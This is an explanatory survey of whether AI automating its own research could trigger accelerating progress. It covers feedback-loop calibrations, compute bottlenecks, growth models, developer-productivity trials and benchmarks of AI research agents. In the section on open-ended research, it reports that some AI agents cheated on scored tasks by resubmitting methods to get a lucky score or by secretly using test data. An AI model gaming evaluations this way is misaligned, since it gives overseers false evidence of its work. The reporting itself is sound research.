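The simulation begins after full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself now, when people and AI share the work. They combine researchers, AI systems and compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. Whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute is a separate dispute, but this simplification lets them use past data on human research to judge what AI research would achieve. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

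returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort, at 1. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Staff at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown about as fast, so research effort has too, however the companies divide their spending between people and chips. This method is valid only while algorithms improve at a steady rate, so it would fail if the feedback loop strengthened.

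Each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency, or one unit on a natural-logarithm scale, adds 6.5 ECI points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them, and it assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

These two values give the 15% threshold, since one extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

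Cunningham and colleagues base their 9% estimate of the actual gain on a comparison of two Claude models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The calibration is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59, which is below 1.

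Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. The next models score 4.5 points higher, and research effort rises to about 1.5 times its old level. Algorithms then become a further 1.5 times as efficient, which is less than the initial doubling, and each later round is smaller than the one before. The loop would still be valuable, because it would turn one doubling into about 2.4 doublings if it kept its strength and had time to run through its rounds.

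The estimate of 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that engineers overstate their own uplift, and faster engineering does not speed up research by the same factor. Their suggested method based on cost shares also suggests a lower figure. Older estimates imply that one ECI point makes AI labour worth 15 to 30% more. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems gives the gain in total research effort. AI companies would therefore have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

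An average can also hide a recent rise. In a hypothetical case, the first ten of those 16 points raise research effort by half, and the last six raise it to four times its original level. The gain over the last six points is then about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. Because the actual gain per point seems to be rising, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

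Burtsev found a similar threshold of 1 using different mathematics, and also modeled a case with several laboratories. In that case, improvements that spread between laboratories could make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even if no single laboratory's research would be self-amplifying on its own.

The two calculations can be reconciled because they describe different levels of automation. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency currently adds about 0.6 of a doubling to total research effort. Davidson and Houlden assume that, if AI did all the research, the same doubling would be worth about two doublings of the research workforce. The loop could therefore be too weak now but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

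### What nobody has measured

Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Studies of uplift rarely report which capability gain produced the uplift. The best data would come from a randomised trial comparing researchers who use models of different strength.

AI companies could fill some of the other gaps. They know how much compute they used for models released since 2024, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish such figures. Spending appears to be shifting quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

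This result depends most on the speed of algorithmic progress, because published estimates of it vary so widely. The table shows the calibration at different rates, with everything else unchanged, including threefold growth in research effort.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
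| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

The loop would sustain itself if algorithms improved more than about 6.5-fold a year. Ho estimates tenfold, so on his estimate it would already do so. But even with tenfold progress, the loop would not sustain itself if research effort had grown almost fourfold a year instead of threefold, which is possible given how much more AI the companies now use. Nor would it if the true uplift were twofold, because the gain per ECI point would then be a little over 4% and the strength of the loop about 0.6.

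## Models that add limits, chips and investment

The calculations so far mostly treated research effort as one quantity. Modeling its inputs separately usually lowers the estimate of what AI can do with a fixed stock of chips. The estimated effect of AI is larger in models where it also improves the chips and earns the money to buy more of them.

### A ceiling set by experimental compute

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research it is

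R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, and L is combined human and AI research labour. The weight on compute, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If research labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

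Suppose the two weights are equal and σ is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to R = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. Now suppose AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same. Ten times the labour raises research effort to 1.82, and 100 times raises it to 1.98. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero but 0.5/K stays at 0.5, so research effort can't rise above 2.

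The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback loop once AI can replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion still only requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. The only exception would be a field where ideas get easier to find as it advances, but then a fixed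 team of humans could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

AI progress could still speed up greatly before a shortage of compute stops the loop. With σ at 0.8, research effort could rise up to 16-fold before reaching that limit, and several years of progress might happen in one. People who agree that compute will eventually stop the loop can therefore have very different expectations for the next decade.

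### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of staff numbers, the average wage, research compute and the rental price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes and σ is high.

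Measured this way, σ was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. But a given amount of computation may contribute less to research as models grow. An experiment that would have been close to full scale in 2018 is tiny next to a model trained in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

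The answers differ because computation became cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that an experiment near full scale became more expensive. Companies kept paying for large experiments as their price rose, as one would expect if researchers' work cannot substitute for them.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting that fraction wrong would matter much less than if it had changed over time. In the second version, the assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". In the first version, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. With equal weights, that would put the ceiling at more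 than 300 times current research effort, so a bottleneck would exist but hardly matter in practice.

Researchers might also get around a shortage of large experiments by choosing them more carefully, or by learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu model the second possibility as a multiplier on the number of experiments. If a laboratory can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their conclusion, because the number of experiments still stops growing. That number would keep growing only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, and nobody has measured whether it does.

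### Training time, data and scale

The loop also can't run faster than laboratories can train and test new models, as Burtsev found. Developers could shorten this cycle, since an algorithm that is twice as efficient can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips. Some improvements, such as better tools for a finished model, don't require a new training run. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly changed when they allowed time for training. Even a laboratory that needed three months per model would be moving very quickly compared with factory electrification.

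Data may be a tighter limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists it alongside compute as an input whose slow growth could hold back software. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He counts better filtering of the text used for the main training, and the examples and practice problems that companies spend large sums on for later training. Cunningham and colleagues reply that filtering looks like a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce the practice problems. They also cite Ho's study of language models, which found that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage of data.

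Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why it matters that algorithms have improved faster at large scale, as Gundlach found:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the lab gets more chips.

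Researchers may have favoured large-scale algorithms only because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could instead make small training runs more efficient, as university laboratories already do. But they would be giving up the direction in which progress has been fastest.

### The work that only people can do

Human judgement could become the scarce input if AI can run experiments but cannot tell which ones are worth running. Tadepalli (2026) models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by dividing AI research into many tasks, all of which matter to the result. Better AI raises both capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much of that work each chip can do.

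Improving only AI's efficiency or only its capability is not enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the work still can't be completed until people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips over them, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

The most research that a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour is

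L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is now the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks. If σ is zero, meaning research needs every task in fixed proportion, research output can reach at most ten times what the researchers could produce alone, because they can all work on the remaining 10%. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. The loop can therefore accelerate without AI doing all the research, as long as the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

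Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of work shrinks. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with slightly under half of the growth coming from software and the rest from compute. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling brings about 60% of the work AI could not yet do within its reach. On these figures, software progress alone cuts the human share by about two-thirds a year. Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains mainly from the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, combined with older estimates from training. The combined estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

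Progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. The ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree, so, as Tadepalli stresses, the 49% is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust finding.

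The capability estimate is less certain than its range suggests. It assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and that METR's 96 test tasks vary in length as real research tasks do. But an AI system with a ten-hour time horizon on software tasks may still be unable to decide which of two projects to drop, even if an experienced researcher could do so in ten minutes. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its results describe only whether AI can take over enough of the thinking.

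### Narrow gains and growth spurts

AI systems learn fastest where they can check their own work quickly. A program that rewrites code can run the new version, time it and try again thousands of times a day. Finding out whether a new way of selling insurance works may take a year, and the result will also depend on many other things. The shortage of good data is therefore worse for most jobs than for programming or mathematics. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad capabilities that employers need.

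Their model shows how broad capability could stall while algorithms kept improving. For example, if the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency added ten points to a measure of broad capability, and each later doubling added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points, however quickly the doublings came.

The separation might not last. An AI system built to raise benchmark scores could find a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with many ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't estimate how likely they are.

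AI may also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even if the process used no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model, where a fair test takes a lot of resources.

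During such a spurt, the loop could pass every test for self-sustaining acceleration. A laboratory's figures for one year of fast progress therefore can't show how long the acceleration would last, unless they also show which parts of the work improved and how much further each could improve.

### From AI research to the whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the intelligence explosion into mainstream growth economics with "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a paper first circulated in 2017. As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the three economists reduced Good's argument to a single equation, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability. The equation makes an explosion possible rather than certain, depending on whether each gain is harder or easier to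 achieve than the last.

Aghion and his co-authors also stressed that the tasks slowest to improve can hold back growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. If AI could design a house for nothing, the price of the house would fall only by the designer's share, and builders would account for almost the whole cost. Further progress in design would not lower the price. In the same way, an economy that automates most tasks can end up growing only as fast as it improves the few that remain, so Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

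Davidson and his three co-authors extended this work in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), where "explosive" means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Their model links software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. Better software gives every sector more AI workers, including the sector that designs chips, and better chips can run more of those workers. The extra output pays for more research and more chips.

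Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can be self-sustaining when combined. The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage increase in one sector's pace of progress when technology in that sector or the other improves by 1%.

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the pace of software progress | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Effect on the pace of chip progress | 0.4% | 0.5% |

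A sector's growth rate falls unless its progress speeds up by at least 1% for each 1% it improves. When only one sector improves by 1%, its own progress speeds up by less than that, 0.6% for software and 0.5% for chips. If both improve by 1%, software progress speeds up by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0% and chip progress by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9%. Software's growth rate then holds steady while that of chips falls, so the system as a whole slows down. If each sector's effect on the other is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the sums are 1.1% and 1.0%, and the system accelerates.

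The dominant eigenvalue of such a table, or matrix, plays the same role as the strength of a single loop. It is 0.95 with cross effects of 0.4 and 1.05 with cross effects of 0.5. Software falls short of 1 by 0.4 and chips by 0.5, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.20. With only two sectors, the system accelerates if the two cross effects multiply to more than that. They multiply to 0.16 in the weaker case, which does not accelerate, and 0.25 in the stronger case, which does.

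Because the cross effects multiply, one weak effect can break the combined loop. If better chips raised the pace of software progress by 0.8%, but better software raised the pace of chip progress by only 0.1%, the product would be 0.08 and progress would slow. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI can speed up chip development.

### How little automation might be enough

Davidson and colleagues fitted their model to past data on how quickly research gets harder in each sector and on labour's share of national income. In the model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and growth would become explosive at 13%. Tasks in chip research count for several times as much as tasks in making ordinary goods, because hardware research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly than other fields.

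The figure of 13 per cent is surprisingly low because the model makes a generous assumption. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so more AI labour always helps and the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important in reality. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have shown how bottlenecks would make growth trail off, as each additional AI worker adds less to output than the one before. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

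Their best-known result is that growth could become infinite within six years if AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation is illustrative and leaves out bottlenecks. If the combined loop is only slightly above the threshold, growth in the same model can take many decades to become infinite, and workers would notice little change for much of that time.

### Money as part of the loop

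Investment can strengthen the loop long before AI changes the whole economy, because a single company can spend its revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model by adding up three contributions: the loop inside AI research, extra spending on training compute and data, and extra spending on research compute. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

Their calibration put the loop inside AI research at about 0.6, so investment would have to supply the other 0.4. Suppose that compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, and leave data aside. On their figures, the loop would then close if each extra ECI point raised the company's budget by about 4%:

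0.04 × 6.5 × (1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.43

The 6.5 is the ECI figure from their calibration. The 1 in the brackets stands for spending on training compute, and the 2/3 for spending on research compute.

It is hard to say whether the real figure is above 4%. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but some of that growth comes from more customers using existing models. Most of the companies' money also comes from investors, who are paying for what they expect AI to earn later. Their funding lets the loop advance before any effect on the economy appears, but the loop could stop abruptly if they changed their minds.

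This link is still weak in the economy as a whole, because AI has so far added little to measured output. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote both papers, raises a further limit, which he calls "running out of GDP". Spending on AI can't grow several times faster than the economy forever, so at some point the economy would have to grow faster to pay for more chips.

The loops that involve hardware may be stronger than the one in software, but they are slower. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research group Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and they apply only once AI can do the research. It makes sense that chip production gets a higher figure than chip technology, because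 a company can build a second chip factory like the first without any new ideas. But the extra chips can't help until the factory is finished.

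## Experiments and tests of how much AI speeds up research

Estimates of the feedback loop depend on how much AI speeds up research, and randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure this. The main trials so far have studied software developers, whose work resembles the engineering side of AI research. Other experiments give a research problem to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps.

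### Trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 developers of large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. The developers worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

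Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Everyone had expected AI to save time, and the developers still believed afterwards that it had.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Earlier experiments had found large speedups, but often on artificial tasks. In one, developers were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a program that probably resembles many examples in the models' training data.

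The models in the trial are now far out of date, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current AI. The developers also misjudged their own speed, and that matters more today than the figure itself because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

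METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the study measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if a developer withholds a single task. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

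*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for selection using how the effect varied between tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, the estimated speedup rises from 6% to 20%. But the data don't cover tasks that nobody submitted. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

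Newer ways of working have also made time harder to measure. A developer who sets an agent to work on one task and does another while waiting can't easily say how long either took.

### Tests with an automatic score

Agents working alone are easier to test. METR's RE-Bench has seven problems in research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI systems. Agents and human experts get the same time limits, and a program scores their results. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, agents in 2025 did better than people over the first two hours and then fell behind. Charles Foster of METR thought the test was very different from real AI R&D because its problems are self-contained and easy to check.

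Most tests of AI research ability share this design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many. MLE-Bench, for example, uses 75 data-science competitions, and PostTrainBench asks agents to improve small language models within a fixed time. Scores have risen quickly. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published study from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

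That last figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also describes a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model, and it repeatedly rewrites and times the code to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

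This is a large improvement in 11 months. But both figures measure how fast the finished code runs, not how long the work took, so they don't show that Claude does research 13 times as fast as a person. The starting code also had a lot of room for improvement, since it could be made 52 times as fast.

Agents have gained much less on code that people had already improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a version from near the end of that series and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

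People spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement in the speedrun, by METR's very uncertain estimate, and most of their time goes into ideas that fail. METR therefore compared how much people and AI achieve for the same money. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they do equally well, and above it human work is better value. For the six models, it ranged from zero to $3,300. However, Kirgis and colleagues mention a large automated search by Prime Intellect on the same speedrun that reportedly beat its human baseline.

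### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and found that the length of tasks agents could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic reports that it has more recently doubled about every four months. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours two years later.

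The highest time-horizon estimates are unreliable because few of the test tasks are still too hard for the models. Estimating a horizon means finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, which requires enough tasks longer than that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January were eight hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also became sensitive to the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

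METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. The trend has therefore continued past the point where the old tasks stopped being useful.

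A horizon of one week on these tasks doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR itself had listed between its original tasks and real work. A program can score all of those tasks, none involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Each difference probably makes the tests easier than real work.

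### Open-ended research

Research often has no automatic score, and part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on this kind of work using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing credit. The original authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

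The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was judgement. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses human experts later raised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

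Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own way of answering the question. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development requires this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, the failures matter less for the feedback loop.

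AI agents did much better when they had scores to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to fix ten known faults in small AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and checked its scores on three to five tests. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

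For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults for which people had proposed an idea, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

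In an earlier project that Anthropic describes, AI agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Good scores need checking because AI agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to get a better score by luck, and others had secretly used test data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greater in research that nobody can easily check, where people and AI could miss the same errors and become confident in a wrong result.

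Two tests from November 2026 cover work that automatic scores leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the METR update, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with such agents, with the old drafts and failed attempts kept in the project files. An agent passes a task only if it meets every item on a checklist. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Three of those five would have passed about 69% if the checklist had not covered earlier decisions and what was already in the project files.

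One task was to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got training running again, but one changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the project's reference paper. Both attempts would have passed a test that checked only whether training resumed.

Real tasks inside an AI laboratory also look harder than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison with METR's tasks is rough, because OpenAI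 estimated both the success rates and the task lengths. The agents' success rate also doubled in seven months, which is fast progress.

### From a faster task to faster research

Speeding up half of a research project has the same limited effect as speeding up half of a training run. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent writing code and five on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 10 times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

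overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 20 |

Tests with automatic scores mainly provide evidence about s, and they probably measure it on the kind of work where it is highest, because AI improves fastest on work that a computer can check. The formula also leaves out the time spent checking AI's work. If reviewing the code took a day in the example above, the project would take 6.5 days and the speedup would fall to about 1.5.

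Workers' own estimates show a similar gap between gains in speed and gains in useful work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that people use AI for extra work that has become easier but isn't very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

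Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The limit in Amdahl's law could rise, because AI may take over more of the work now left to people, including decisions about what to do next. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already good at this. It also has some evidence that their judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unhelpful path, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see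 how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so these figures don't show that AI has better judgement than its researchers.

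## What has been observed inside AI companies

The feedback loop matters only if it helps AI companies improve their models faster. Set tests can't establish whether it does, but company records might. In autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic has kept most of the evidence behind it secret.

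### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models and relied on them for much of its data analysis.

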